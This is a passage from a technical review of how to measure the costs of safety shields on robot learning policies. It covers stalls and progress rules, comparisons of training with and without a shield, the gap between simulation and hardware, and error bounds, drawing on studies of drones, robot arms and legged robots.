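| Avoid failure and reach | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Avoid failure, reach and stay safe | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The first and third shields avoided failure about equally often, and the difference is within chance. Yet the first got the robot across safely in seven episodes and the third in 869. This gap doesn't appear in the safety results, and an override rate wouldn't reveal it either, since a shield that makes a walking robot jump has to change many of its actions. Oh and colleagues also show a real Go2 making the jump with the third shield, but don't report a success rate on hardware.

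The same comparison in simulated car races produced a stall that a speed threshold would miss. The car with the avoid-only shield stayed blocked behind a slower opponent and averaged one lasting overtake per race, compared with 9.6 for the car with the third shield. Both cars avoided collisions in about 98% of 1,000 races, but the blocked car took 111 seconds to finish two laps, while the other took 97. In a race, the distance to the car in front is a better measure of progress than speed.

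Even the third shield doesn't guarantee that the robot will jump. Its proof shows that crossing the gap safely stays possible, and that a robot which has landed safely stays safe. A robot that stood forever at a spot from which it could still make the jump would satisfy the shield's condition at every step. This didn't happen in the experiment because the walking policy kept driving the robot forwards. With a more cautious policy under the same shield, the robot might never leave the near side.

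### Why forbidding is not enough

The reason is what a safety rule can express. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a rule is a safety rule if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and no later behaviour can undo it. "Never hit the table" is a safety rule because the violation is already final at the moment of collision.

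No finite recording can prove that a robot has broken the rule "reach the goal eventually", because no matter how long the robot has stood still, it might set off at the next step. A shield for safety rules intervenes only to prevent violations that a finite recording can prove, so if standing still is safe, it does not intervene when the robot stalls.

One remedy is to add a deadline. "Reach the goal within 60 seconds" is a safety rule, since a 60-second recording can prove a violation. But if a person blocks the only doorway for 61 seconds, the robot cannot meet the deadline without breaking the rule against collisions.

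Another remedy is to enforce progress without a deadline. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, do this with rules such as G F charge, where G again means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". Together they require the robot to return to its charging station again and again, without fixing a time. From a map of which actions can lead where, their method computes a strategy template, which sorts some of the actions into groups:

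- Unsafe actions, which the robot must never take.
- Actions it may take only a limited number of times, because repeating them forever would break the rule.
- Groups of progress actions. If the robot keeps coming back to a place where such a group is available, it must keep taking an action from the group.

The shield adjusts the policy's action probabilities. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and lowers the probability of a limited action each time the robot takes it. For each group of progress actions, it counts how often the robot could have taken one but didn't, and raises the probability of those actions in proportion to that count. The count returns to zero when the robot takes one.

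Suppose a robot stands at an open door that leads to its charger, and at each step the policy waits with probability 0.9 and drives through with probability 0.1. Without the shield, the robot has a 35% chance of still waiting after ten steps. The shield adds 0.1 to the weight of driving through for every step the robot has waited, then rescales the two weights so that they sum to one. After five steps, the probability of driving through is 0.6 ÷ 1.5, or 40%, and the chance that the robot is still waiting after ten steps falls to 1%. The shield also removes any action whose probability drops below a small threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it would rule out waiting after 170 steps.

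The amount added determines how strongly the shield pushes the robot to make progress. Anand and colleagues tested the shield in 383 simulated grid worlds, where a robot earned reward in one region but had to keep visiting another. Larger amounts led to more visits and less reward, especially when the regions were far apart. They also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander, which landed safely but not always on its pad. They ran no tests on hardware, and the method needs a kind of map that few robots working from camera images have.

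A rule without a deadline is also easy to satisfy in theory. Anand and colleagues point out that a robot whose policy gives every action some probability will eventually visit the required region without any shield, as long as it can always get there, but that in practice it will do so extremely rarely. So an engineer testing a shield that enforces such a rule should report how often the robot makes progress, for example in visits per hour.

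Progress rules also complicate the counts from earlier sections. If the shield makes a waiting robot drive on, it overrides an action that endangered nobody, and that override would be labelled unnecessary. The log therefore needs a column for the rule behind each override, because otherwise a shield that ends stalls would appear to over-block more than one that causes them.

### Non-blocking shields

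A shield is non-blocking if a robot that has always obeyed it still has at least one allowed action left. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this property realizability and prove it for their own shields. The strategy templates of Anand and colleagues have a similar property.

These proofs hold for the model, but a real robot can end up outside it. In the cart example from the first section, suppose a person is in the marked zone and the camera reports three free cells when there are only two. The shield allows full speed, and one step later the cart is at the line with no free cells and a speed of 2. With a person in the zone, the only allowed speed there is 0, but the cart can slow down only to 1. The set of allowed actions is empty, although the shield is non-blocking in the model.

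Shields that solve an optimisation problem can face the same situation if several limits conflict. Grover and colleagues (2019) state that the guarantee against collisions holds only as long as the problem has a solution. When there is no solution, software that stops the robot can cause a stall, while software that passes on the policy's command, as in the drone tests described earlier, leaves the robot unprotected. An engineer should count the steps with no solution separately and state which of the two the software does.

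A non-blocking shield can still stall a robot, because standing still counts as an action and a shield that allows nothing else meets the definition. The two robots that meet head-on, for example, are always allowed to stay where they are. A claim that a shield never runs out of actions therefore doesn't rule out deadlock, and the engineer still has to measure stalled time.

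## Measuring what overrides cost the learned policy

A shield can make a robot perform worse even if the robot never stalls. The robot may take longer, follow its path less closely, or miss a grasp because the shield has just pushed its arm aside. An engineer can measure this loss in performance by running the same policy with and without the shield. The result also depends on training, since a policy trained with a shield reacts to overrides differently from one trained without it.

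### Four combinations of training and running

A full comparison tests two policies, one trained with the shield and one trained without it, each with the shield on and off. Comparing any two of these four conditions measures a different effect.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Policy trained without the shield: shield on against off | What the shield costs a policy that has never met it |
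| Shield on: policy trained with the shield against policy trained without | What the policy gains by practising with the shield |
| Policy trained with the shield: shield on against off | How far the policy has come to rely on the shield |
| Shield off: policy trained with the shield against policy trained without | Whether practice made the policy itself safer, or only more timid |

The two policies should have the same reward, amount of training and starting positions, or differences between them will have several possible causes. The two cells without a shield are hard to fill on a physical robot. Foam obstacles and virtual limits make this possible for some tasks, but for others the engineer has to use simulation and label the results as simulated.

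Few studies fill all four cells on hardware. A missing cell limits the claims a study can support, though it isn't a fault in itself. For example, the first comparison alone can't show whether more training would eliminate a drop in performance.

### Success, safe success, time and reward

In the invented log from earlier sections, 16 of the 20 shielded episodes finished. Suppose the engineer runs the same policy 20 times without the shield, in a hall with soft obstacles.

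| Invented, 20 episodes each | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 17 | 16 |
| Task completed safely | 12 | 16 |
| Task completed with a violation | 5 | 0 |
| Task not completed | 3 | 4 |

With the shield, the robot has one fewer success in 20 episodes but four more safe successes, because the unshielded robot hit something in five of its successful runs.

The net gain of four can hide episodes that the shield made worse. The shielded robot failed in four episodes. If the unshielded robot finished all four safely, the shield spoiled four good runs and rescued eight bad ones. If all four also went wrong without the shield, it spoiled none. Either way, the totals are 12 safe successes without the shield and 16 with it. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by starting both robots from the same 20 positions and counting the episodes that were safe successes without the shield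 and failures with it. That count is the closest thing to a direct measure of the harm done by the shield, although a policy that acts partly at random will sometimes fail on a second try even when the shield is not the cause.

Completion times should be compared only on episodes that both robots finished safely, and the report should give the number of those episodes. In four of the invented episodes, the shielded robot took 50 seconds. If the unshielded robot finished those four in 30 seconds without touching anything, the shield added 20 seconds to each. If it was faster because it brushed past a person, its time is not a fair benchmark.

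Reward, the score a policy learns to maximise, can show losses too small to turn a success into a failure. In their Crazyflie flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gave the drone a reward of exp(−2*d*²) at each step, where *d* is its distance from the reference path in metres. The reward is 1 on the path, 0.98 at 10 centimetres away and 0.61 at half a metre. They trained some policies with extra penalties but left all penalties out of the reported return, which is the sum of rewards over a flight. Otherwise, a policy penalised for overrides in training could have scored badly because of those penalties, however well it did the task.

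### A drone that practised with its shield

The study, published in January 2025, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a predictive shield that plans several steps ahead. It changed the training in three ways:

- The shield corrected the policy's actions during training as well as afterwards.
- The policy lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction.
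- Every training episode started in a state from which the shield could find a safe way on.

The second change replaces the step reward *r* with

r − α‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²,

where α sets how much the corrections hurt. Two kinds of baseline trained without the shield. A plain one got no penalty at all, and the others lost a fixed amount of reward for each step outside the limits.

In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies with and without the shield, then tested each with the shield on and off. Policies trained without the shield had lower return when it was switched on, while those trained with it did as well or better. With the shield off, every policy broke the limits, including those trained with it, although stronger penalties led to fewer violations. A policy that triggers few overrides in a shielded test may therefore still need its shield.

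The figure-of-eight flights compare policies on hardware in the two cells where the shield is on. The researchers flew five policies five times each. Three were trained with the shield at different values of α, and two were baselines.

| Change from training with the shield (shield on in every test) | Against the plain baseline | Against a baseline penalised for leaving the limits |
|---|---|---|
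| Return, simulated | up to 7.3% higher | up to 2.0% higher |
| Rate of change of the inputs, simulated | up to 75% lower | up to 7.8% lower |
| Return, measured on hardware | up to 20% higher | up to 1.5% higher |
| Rate of change of the inputs, measured on hardware | up to 35% lower | 7% higher |

These are relative changes. "Up to" refers to the best of several penalty strengths, which somewhat overstates the benefit of shielded training. The simulated and real drones also flew different paths.

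On the real drone, the policy trained with the shield earned 20% more return than one trained without any information about the limits. It earned almost no more than one penalized in training for crossing them, and its flight was slightly rougher. Most of the 20% therefore probably comes from learning where the limits are, which a policy can do without a shield. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the real tests were too simple to separate the methods further. They also suspect that the gain over the policy trained without the limits was larger on hardware because the shield had to allow for a larger model error there, which made it more cautious.

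Evaluating only the final flights misses the penalised baseline's violations during training. In simulation, the baseline with the fewest violations still broke the limits in 67% of its training steps, against 0.22% for the policy trained with the shield. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but the baseline's rate would rule out training it on a real drone.

### Pushed off the demonstrated path

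Many current robot policies can't practise with a shield in this way because they learn from recordings of people doing the task, not by trial and error. One common type, the diffusion policy, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements like those in the recordings. Such a policy is reliable near the paths people took but has little data to guide it elsewhere.

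A barrier-function filter can therefore push the policy into situations its demonstrations didn't cover, as mentioned earlier. When a person's hand comes close, the filter moves the arm away, often to a place where the camera images differ from those in the demonstrations. The arm is safe there, but the policy may be unable to resume its task.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested a shield that avoids this by changing the arm's speed and never its path:

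1. The policy proposes a sequence of joint movements.
2. Software turns the next few into one smooth trajectory.
3. About a thousand times a second, the shield checks whether the arm could take one more small step along the trajectory and then stop in time, given everywhere the person could move.
4. If so, the arm goes on. If not, it brakes along the same trajectory and waits.

The researchers also gave the policy only camera images and joint angles, not the arm's velocity, so a slowed or stopped arm produces the same kind of input as an arm at an ordinary point on its path. If a policy did read velocities, even this gentle braking might produce inputs unlike its training data.

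A real Franka arm had to put red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones. It succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts with the path-keeping shield and in 43% with a barrier-function filter. The abstract's claim of outperforming barrier functions "by up to 68%" comes from simulation, where the average success was 72% against 4%. Both gaps are in percentage points. In relative terms, the real arm succeeded 1.8 times as often with the path-keeping shield, and the simulated one 18 times as often. The paper also reports a 51% higher success rate "overall", which appears to be an average of a simulated gap and the hardware one, so it isn't the gap in either setting.

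The simulated results also show why the unshielded baseline has to run the same software as the shielded robot.

| Simulated, average over three tasks | Task success |
|---|---|
| Original controller, no shield | 91% |
| Shield's own trajectory software, braking switched off | 70% |
| Path-keeping shield, no contact allowed | 69% |
| Path-keeping shield, gentle contact allowed | 72% |
| Barrier-function filter | 4% |

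The path-keeping shield seems to reduce performance by about 20 points compared with the original controller, but nearly all of that loss is present even with the braking switched off. Römer and colleagues attribute this loss to small errors in converting the policy's commands from hand positions to joint angles, which the original controller doesn't need to do. The overrides themselves reduce performance very little. An engineer who installs a shield along with a new controller needs the middle row's comparison, with the new controller running and braking off, to avoid attributing the controller's losses to the shield.

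A new controller can also make the shield look better than it is. With nobody near the arm, the trajectory software's smoother planning cut the average sorting time from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds, without any contribution from the shield.

The shielded and unshielded policies did almost equally well at the task on hardware.

| Measured on hardware, 30 attempts each | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Unshielded steps that broke the safety rule |
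|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a hand, vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding with a fork | 63% | 63% | 85% |

No row differs by more than one attempt in 30. Safe success, however, was 0% in every unshielded row and equal to plain success in every shielded one. The safety rule prohibits much more than contact. In the sorting task, it requires the arm to stand still whenever the person could possibly reach it, so an arm that kept moving at such a moment broke the rule even if nobody came near. The unshielded arm would have scored higher under a looser rule, such as no actual contact. The shield's safety score was perfect largely because the shield enforces the same rule that the study used to score it.

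In the barrier-function comparison, the arm took 35.8 seconds on average with the barrier function and 32.6 with the path-keeping shield. These averages leave out failed attempts, which distorts them in the way described in the previous section. At the published rates, they cover about 13 attempts with the barrier function and 24 with the path-keeping shield.

### When the obstacle blocks the path

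A robot that only brakes on its path can continue if the obstacle moves away, but it will wait forever in front of a box. *Intervention-Robust VLA* studies this harder case by placing an obstacle across the direct route in every episode, so the arm can finish safely only by taking a detour. It tests two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real Franka arm with a barrier-function filter as the shield.

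Each policy was trained on a different set of 200 demonstrations per task. In the direct set, people took the shortest route, and any obstacles were out of the way. In the varied set, 150 of the demonstrations followed curved or sideways-shifted routes with no obstacle present. In the detour set, people went over an obstacle in the way, or around it to the left or right, in 150 of the demonstrations. All the policies were trained without the shield.

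| Measured on hardware, tasks completed in 20 episodes | No shield, direct set | Shield, direct set | Shield, varied set | Shield, detour set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Close drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Close drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The unshielded policies collided in every episode, so their safe success was zero throughout. The shielded ones never collided.

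With the shield on, π0.5's plain success at closing the drawer on the direct set fell from 45% to 5%, while its safe success rose from 0% to 5%. These changes point in opposite directions, and neither helps much in judging the shield. The last column is more useful because it shows that the arm could close the drawer 90% of the time under the same shield. The shield left plenty of room to do the task, but the policy failed to use it. A large drop in performance after adding a shield is therefore weak evidence of over-blocking until someone has tried a policy that can handle the corrections.

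GR00T N1.5 lost 30 points on the drawer task and gained five on the sponge task, with the same shield and demonstrations. So the effect on performance depends on both the policy and the shield, and a figure measured with one policy is a poor predictor for another.

The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still put the sponge in the basket in 60% and 50% of episodes when trained on the two richer sets, compared with 5% when trained on the direct set. The benefit of detour demonstrations also transferred between tasks. A policy trained on 100 detour demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task closed the drawer in 65% of shielded episodes.

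The study also ran the better-trained policies on the sponge task with the shield off. The policy trained on the varied set avoided collisions in 80% of episodes and the one trained on the detour set in 65%, while the policy trained on the direct set had avoided them in none. With unfamiliar obstacles, the first two figures fell to 50% and 35%. Both policies had therefore learned some avoidance. The detour set gave the most safe successes with the shield on but more collisions than the varied set with it off, so either result alone would have given an incomplete comparison.

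### When success stays level

A robot's success rate can stay steady even when its behavior changes a lot. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) put a barrier-function shield around π0.5 on a simulated arm doing kitchen-style tasks near an object it should leave alone. The shield covers the gripper, wrist and forearm, and uses a camera to track the moving object.

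Averaged over six patterns of motion, task success was 62.9% without the shield and 61.4% with it, while safe success rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. Agarwal's tests could confirm neither a difference in task success nor equality to within three percentage points, so the shield may still reduce task success. Its effect also varied widely between motion patterns. The shield lowered success by 6.9 points when an object slid 150 millimetres and stopped, but raised it by 6.7 points when the object stood still, possibly because the unshielded arm sometimes knocked over things it needed out of its way.

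Splitting the episodes by both outcomes is more informative. The published rates for the stationary-object benchmark give these shares of episodes for a version of the shield that doesn't update the object's position.

| Simulated, 1,600 episodes each | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, object undisturbed | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task completed, object disturbed | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Task not completed, object undisturbed | 1.5% | 21.9% |
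| Task not completed, object disturbed | 38.5% | 16.4% |

The robot completed 60.0% of its tasks without the shield and 61.6% with it. But safe failures, in which it neither finished the task nor disturbed anything, rose from 1.5% to 21.9% of episodes. Those episodes are the place to look for stalls and over-blocking. Not all of these failures were caused by the shield, because the unshielded robot failed and disturbed the object in 38.5% of episodes, and some of those probably became safe failures with the shield.

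"Disturbed" here means that the object moved more than a millimetre in total, which includes objects the arm never touched directly. When Agarwal counted only episodes with recorded contact between arm and object, the collision rate in the moving-object tests fell from 65.6% to 53.9% without the shield and from 27.3% to 13.2% with it. The battery study's figures also depend on how it defines harm.

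To make π0.5 run faster on a small computer, Agarwal trimmed its input and halved the number of steps it uses to refine each movement. In one of the moving-object tests, this made no significant difference without the shield, but with the shield on, task success fell by 4.2 points and safe success by 3.5, both significant. The shield corrected about a quarter of all control steps both before and after the change. An engineer who checked only the override rate and the new policy's unshielded performance would therefore have missed the loss.

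Agarwal also tested the shield on an SO-101, a small physical arm, running 16 episodes with the shield and 16 without it while someone moved the object by hand.

| Measured on hardware, 16 episodes each | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Arm touched the object | 11 | 3 |
| Task completed | 13 | 11 |

The study doesn't report how many successes were safe, but the other counts set limits. The unshielded arm avoided touching the object in five episodes, so it had at most five safe successes. The shielded arm completed 11 tasks and touched the object in three episodes, so it had at least eight. The shield therefore increased the number of safe successes, but 16 episodes are too few to tell whether it reduced task success overall.

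### A low override rate from a timid policy

If a shield's overrides reduce performance, one natural response is to train the policy to cause fewer of them. The override rate then falls, but the reason can be good or bad. The 2023 experiments by Thumm and colleagues, mentioned earlier, include an example of each.

In the bad case, the penalty from the first section taught an agent to avoid the shield "at all cost". The agent was a simulated robot that had to drive to the correct button among several while moving obstacles crossed its path. Thumm and colleagues describe the penalty as only slightly too high, but it spoiled the agent, and a chart of overrides alone would have made the training look very successful.

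The better result comes from a simulated six-joint arm reaching for targets near a person. With the shield alone, the arm made an emergency stop in about 2.5% of the policy's steps. Two methods cut this to around 0.25% by looking further ahead than the shield does. Before each movement, they check whether the arm could complete it and then brake without any chance of reaching the person. If it couldn't, one method tries random alternatives until one passes, and the other shortens the movement to the longest stretch that looks free. The first method didn't reduce the arm's reward, and the second reduced it slightly.

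The 0.25% counts only emergency stops. Both methods also change the policy's action before the shield would have had to act, and each such change is also an override by the definition used here. The tenfold drop is therefore a drop in braking, which people near the arm would notice, and doesn't mean that overrides as a whole fell tenfold. The evidence from the real arm is a video showing smoother movements, with no counts.

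A third approach in the same study constrained the learning algorithm to keep the number of stops below a set limit while maximising reward. It found no good policy for the arm, even after a long search for settings. In the button task, it reduced wrong button presses but lost more reward than the method that shortens movements.

The later Crazyflie study used a penalty that grows with the square of the correction, which is less likely to make a policy overly cautious. With α = 1, a correction of 0.05 radians incurs a penalty of 0.0025, and one of 0.25 radians incurs 25 times as much. A fixed penalty is the same for both, so a policy operating near a limit gets the full penalty even for a small correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried α at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 in simulation to choose the penalty's strength. The inputs became smoother with each increase, but the return peaked at α =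 1, beyond which the policy flew worse.

A sweep of this kind is the simplest way to detect an overly cautious policy. Suppose the robot from the invented log is retrained with a penalty, and under the same shield its per-step override rate falls from 4.5% to 0.5%, but it completes nine episodes instead of 16. The override rate alone would make this look like progress. If the override rate falls and safe success holds steady, the policy has found better routes, but if both fall, it has probably become too cautious.

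### The case that filtering need not cost performance

Engineers often assume that a shield always costs some performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that under certain conditions it costs none. Their result concerns a "perfect" filter, their name for the most permissive filter from the first section, which overrides only actions that would take the robot out of its largest possible safe set. In symbols, with *A*(s) for the safe actions in state *s* and φ for the filter,

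φ(s, a) is always in A(s), and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A(s).

In this approach the filter becomes part of the world the policy learns in. The policy proposes what it likes, the filter corrects it, and the policy sees only the consequences and the reward. The argument then has two halves:

1. Take any policy that is safe on its own. A perfect filter never changes its actions, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without. The best filtered policy is therefore at least as good as the best safe one.
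2. Take any policy at all and run it through the filter. The robot then executes only safe actions, so the combination is itself a safe policy. The best filtered policy is therefore no better than the best safe one.

The best possible score in the filtered world must equal the score of the best safe policy in the real world. A policy that comes within some small distance of the first score is therefore equally close to the second. It needs no penalty for overrides and no information about the filter.

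The conditions are strict:

- Every training episode starts in a state from which the robot can be kept safe.
- The world and the reward don't change over time, and the reward is bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and stays the same.
- The same filter runs in training and afterwards.
- The learning algorithm gets close to the best policy, which takes enough training and isn't guaranteed for large neural networks.

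The comparison is with the best safe policy, so a robot that performs better by acting unsafely will still lose some performance under the filter. The researchers tested the idea only on simulated tasks, where they saw no violations during training, and final performance was equal to or better than without the filter.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the proof to two-player games. Their guarantee that an opponent can't exploit the robot's policy holds if both sides stick to safe moves. They tested the approach on four-legged Go2 robots that try to reach a line behind their opponent on a small field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once, so the win rate counts only safe wins. An overly cautious attacker also does poorly, because it must reach the line before time runs out. In simulation, robots that used a learned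 filter during both training and play beat eight other safe-training methods. The researchers also had a real Go2 play against a person.

The learned filter in those games only approximates a perfect one, as does every shield on a real robot. Training with an imperfect shield still teaches the policy to expect overrides, which removes the performance loss caused by surprise, but the policy still can't take the safe actions that the shield wrongly forbids. For example, the shield on the cart from the first section can slow it needlessly before an empty zone. A cart that trains with this shield learns to slow down before the shield intervenes. Its override rate can fall to zero and its ride becomes smooth, but it still reaches the far end of the track later than it could have.

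Once a policy has learned to avoid actions that the shield blocks unnecessarily, counting overrides no longer reveals the over-blocking. An engineer can still detect it in two ways. One is to run the shield, without letting it intervene, on the actions proposed by a policy trained without it, and label the shield's verdicts as described earlier. The other is to train a second policy with a smaller shield margin, in simulation or among foam obstacles, and measure how much faster it finishes its safe runs.

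## Comparing simulation with hardware, with enough trials

A shield that overrides 1% of steps in simulation may override 5% on the robot. The robot may be harder to predict than the simulator, its sensors may be noisier, the policy may get into different situations, or the engineer may have widened the margin before the hardware test. To find the cause, the engineer has to change one of these at a time and run enough trials to tell a real difference from chance.

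### Same policy, same starts, same settings

A fair comparison keeps three things identical in simulation and on hardware:

- the policy, with the same weights and the same number of control steps per second
- the starting positions of the robot and objects, which the engineer measures on the real floor or table and copies into the simulator
- the shield's settings, including its margin, its fallback and its error bound, which is the largest prediction error the shield allows for

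The simulation and hardware trials should both use the settings for the real robot. A margin tuned in simulation may be too small to be safe on hardware, but the hardware settings can be run safely in a simulator.

The comparison also needs runs without the shield, both in simulation and on hardware, because a policy often does worse on hardware even without a shield. Suppose a robot in simulation takes 25 seconds without the shield and 28 with it, and on hardware it takes 30 without and 38 with it. The shielded robot is 10 seconds slower on hardware, but 5 of those seconds have nothing to do with the shield. The other 5 come from the delay the shield adds, which grew from 3 seconds in simulation to 8 on hardware.

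### Replaying the hardware log

To find out why overrides increased, the engineer can replay the hardware log through the shield as it was tuned in simulation. The replay runs on an ordinary computer, so the shield's small safety margin puts no one at risk.

1. Feed the shield every logged state and proposed action, and record its verdicts. For the states, use the most accurate record available, such as positions from a motion-capture system.
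2. Raise the error bound to the hardware value and replay the log.
3. Restore the old bound, give the shield the robot's own sensor readings, and replay.
4. Go back to the accurate positions, but deliver them as late as the robot's computer received its readings, add the margin that covers this delay, and replay.
5. Make all three changes together. The verdicts should now match the log. If they don't, the replay leaves something out, such as the shield's memory of earlier steps.

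For the invented log of 8,000 steps, 130 of them hazards, the replay might give these counts.

| Invented, same 8,000 steps | Steps overridden | Safe actions overridden | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield as tuned in simulation | 144 | 64 | 50 |
| Larger error bound only | 272 | 156 | 14 |
| Robot's own sensors only | 184 | 108 | 54 |
| Delay only | 176 | 92 | 46 |
| All three | 360 | 240 | 10 |

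Suppose the simulation-tuned shield overrode 1.2% of steps in the simulator. On the hardware log, it overrides 144 of 8,000 steps, or 1.8%. The shield is the same, so the extra 0.6 points come from the states the policy reached on the real robot and the actions it proposed there. The other three causes account for the remaining 2.7 points of the rise to 4.5%.

The larger error bound adds the most over-blocking (92 safe actions), but it also catches 36 more hazards. Using the robot's own sensors adds 44 unnecessary overrides and lets four more hazards through, so a better sensor would reduce both errors. Both changes raise the override rate, so that rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

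As with the trade-off curve, a replay keeps the robot's path fixed, so it can't show whether the four stuck robots would have finished with the smaller margin.

### Measuring the error bound

An engineer measures the error bound by comparing each recorded state with the state the shield's model predicted one step earlier. If *x* is the recorded state and *z* the predicted one, the error at step *k* is

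w_k = ‖x_{k+1} − z_{k+1}‖,

the square root of the summed squared differences. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the largest such error as the bound in simulation. On their real Crazyflie drone the largest error was about six times as big, but the two figures come from different set-ups.

| | Simulation study | Hardware flights |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the model's state | 12 | 6 |
| Action the shield corrects | thrust of four rotors | desired roll and pitch angles |
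| Control steps per second | 50 | 25 |
| Source of the errors | random actions from random states | flights without the shield |
| Largest error | 0.0205 | 0.1267 |
| Bound the shield used | 0.0205 | 0.0515 |

The hardware model is simpler, and each of its steps is twice as long, which gives errors more time to grow. The error also adds together values in metres, metres per second and radians, and the simulation's total includes rotation speeds that the hardware's leaves out. So the ratio of six doesn't measure how much less predictable the real drone is. A like-for-like comparison would set the hardware error against the six-number model's error in the detailed simulator used to train the policies for the hardware flights.

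The researchers found many outliers in the hardware errors, so they replaced the maximum error with the mean plus three standard deviations, 0.0515, as the bound. As a rough estimate, if the whole error is in position and the drone's controller corrects a fifth of any deviation at each step, deviations can build up to five times the bound. That is 0.26 metres with the new bound and 0.63 with the maximum. The shield had to keep the drone within 0.95 metres of the centre, so the new bound would leave the policy 0.69 metres to use instead of 0.32.

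In exchange, the shield's proof no longer covers steps with an error above 0.0515. At most 10% of any set of recorded errors can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the errors followed a bell curve, the share would be only 0.13%, but a bell curve produces few outliers. A 15-second flight has 375 steps, so the proof misses between one step every two flights and 37 steps per flight. An engineer who lowers a bound in this way should report how many recorded errors exceed it and the size of the largest, which here was 2.5 times the bound.

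The drone's shield also had softened limits, which the software could violate at a high penalty so that its optimisation always had a solution. This made the real flights possible, but it also means the solver never reports a failure, so the log should record how far the solver relaxed the limits at each step.

### A bound that the robot updates as it moves

A fixed bound has to cover the robot's worst moments, so it is too wide the rest of the time. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) instead estimate the bound while the robot moves, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*. Their shield protects a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with a laser scanner, and corrects the forward speed and turning rate that a planner proposes.

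The shield models the robot as a simple car and treats any error in that model as a push from an adversary. The researchers generated 1,000 random layouts of round obstacles, each with a push limit of up to 1 m/s, and computed the exact safe set for each. They then trained a neural network to predict how close the robot is to an unavoidable collision from the laser scan and the push limit.

On the robot, the shield estimates that limit from recent movement:

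1. Take the robot's position two seconds ago and work out where the commands since then should have brought it.
2. Divide the gap between that point and the actual position by two seconds. If the robot should have moved 2 metres and moved only 1.6, the push is 0.2 m/s.
3. Collect these estimates over the last two seconds, and drop the highest and lowest tenth.
4. Set the limit to the mean plus two standard deviations. With a mean of 0.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.3 m/s.

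The estimate lags because each limit uses up to four seconds of movement. Lin and colleagues identify this lag as one cause of the remaining collisions. The method also can't distinguish a slippery floor from a slow computer. If a robot starts moving at 1 m/s a tenth of a second late, it is 10 centimetres short after two seconds, and the shield treats this as a disturbance of 0.05 m/s. The researchers report that delay and errors in the position estimate can widen the limit so much that the robot stalls among close obstacles.

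They tested the shield in a maze of walls and round obstacles, once on an ordinary floor and once with an oil-soaked tarp before the first obstacle. The results below are for a policy that had learned to run fast. The ABS shield is an older shield built for this policy.

| Measured on hardware, 10 trials each | No shield | ABS shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor: successes | 9 | 9 | 10 |
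| Ordinary floor: mean speed (m/s) | 1.67 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary floor: share of time shield active | – | 2% | 64% |
| Slippery floor: successes | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Slippery floor: mean speed (m/s) | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| Slippery floor: share of time shield active | – | 3% | 60% |

On the slippery floor, the adaptive shield's overrides were clearly justified. On the ordinary floor, the shield was active nearly two thirds of the time and cut the speed by 44%, for at most one extra success in ten. Some of those overrides were probably unnecessary. The activation rate may also overstate how often the shield changed a command. When a planner supplies the commands, the shield activates near obstacles and then looks for the closest safe command, which can be the one the planner proposed.

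Across five policies, the shield was active 59% of the time on the ordinary floor and 61% on the slippery one, although unshielded robots succeeded in 19 of 50 trials on the ordinary floor and only 2 of 50 on the slippery one. The activation rate may have risen so little partly because the slippery tarp covered only part of the course and the researchers averaged the rates over successful trials only.

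The same study includes simulated runs of three of these policies under ordinary conditions. The shield was active 60%, 46% and 48% of the time in simulation, against 64%, 58% and 61% on hardware. The increase can't be attributed to transfer, because the simulated course was different, with four round obstacles in random places and no walls. Unshielded runs make it possible to measure how much the shield slowed each policy in each setting. The fast policy kept 58% of its unshielded speed in simulation and 56% on hardware, so the shield slowed it about equally in both. A planner with a learned walking policy kept 68% and 52%, so the shield slowed it more on hardware.

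For demonstrations in narrow corridors, the researchers changed the settings again, switching off the shield's extra 0.49-metre margin and ignoring laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. A revised version of *One Filter to Deploy Them All* shows how that margin affects the fast policy in simulation, with unusual loads and floor friction.

| Simulated, 100 trials each | No margin | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 m |
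|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 19 | 21 | 22 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean speed (m/s) | 1.70 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| Share of time shield active | 28% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 47% | 59% |

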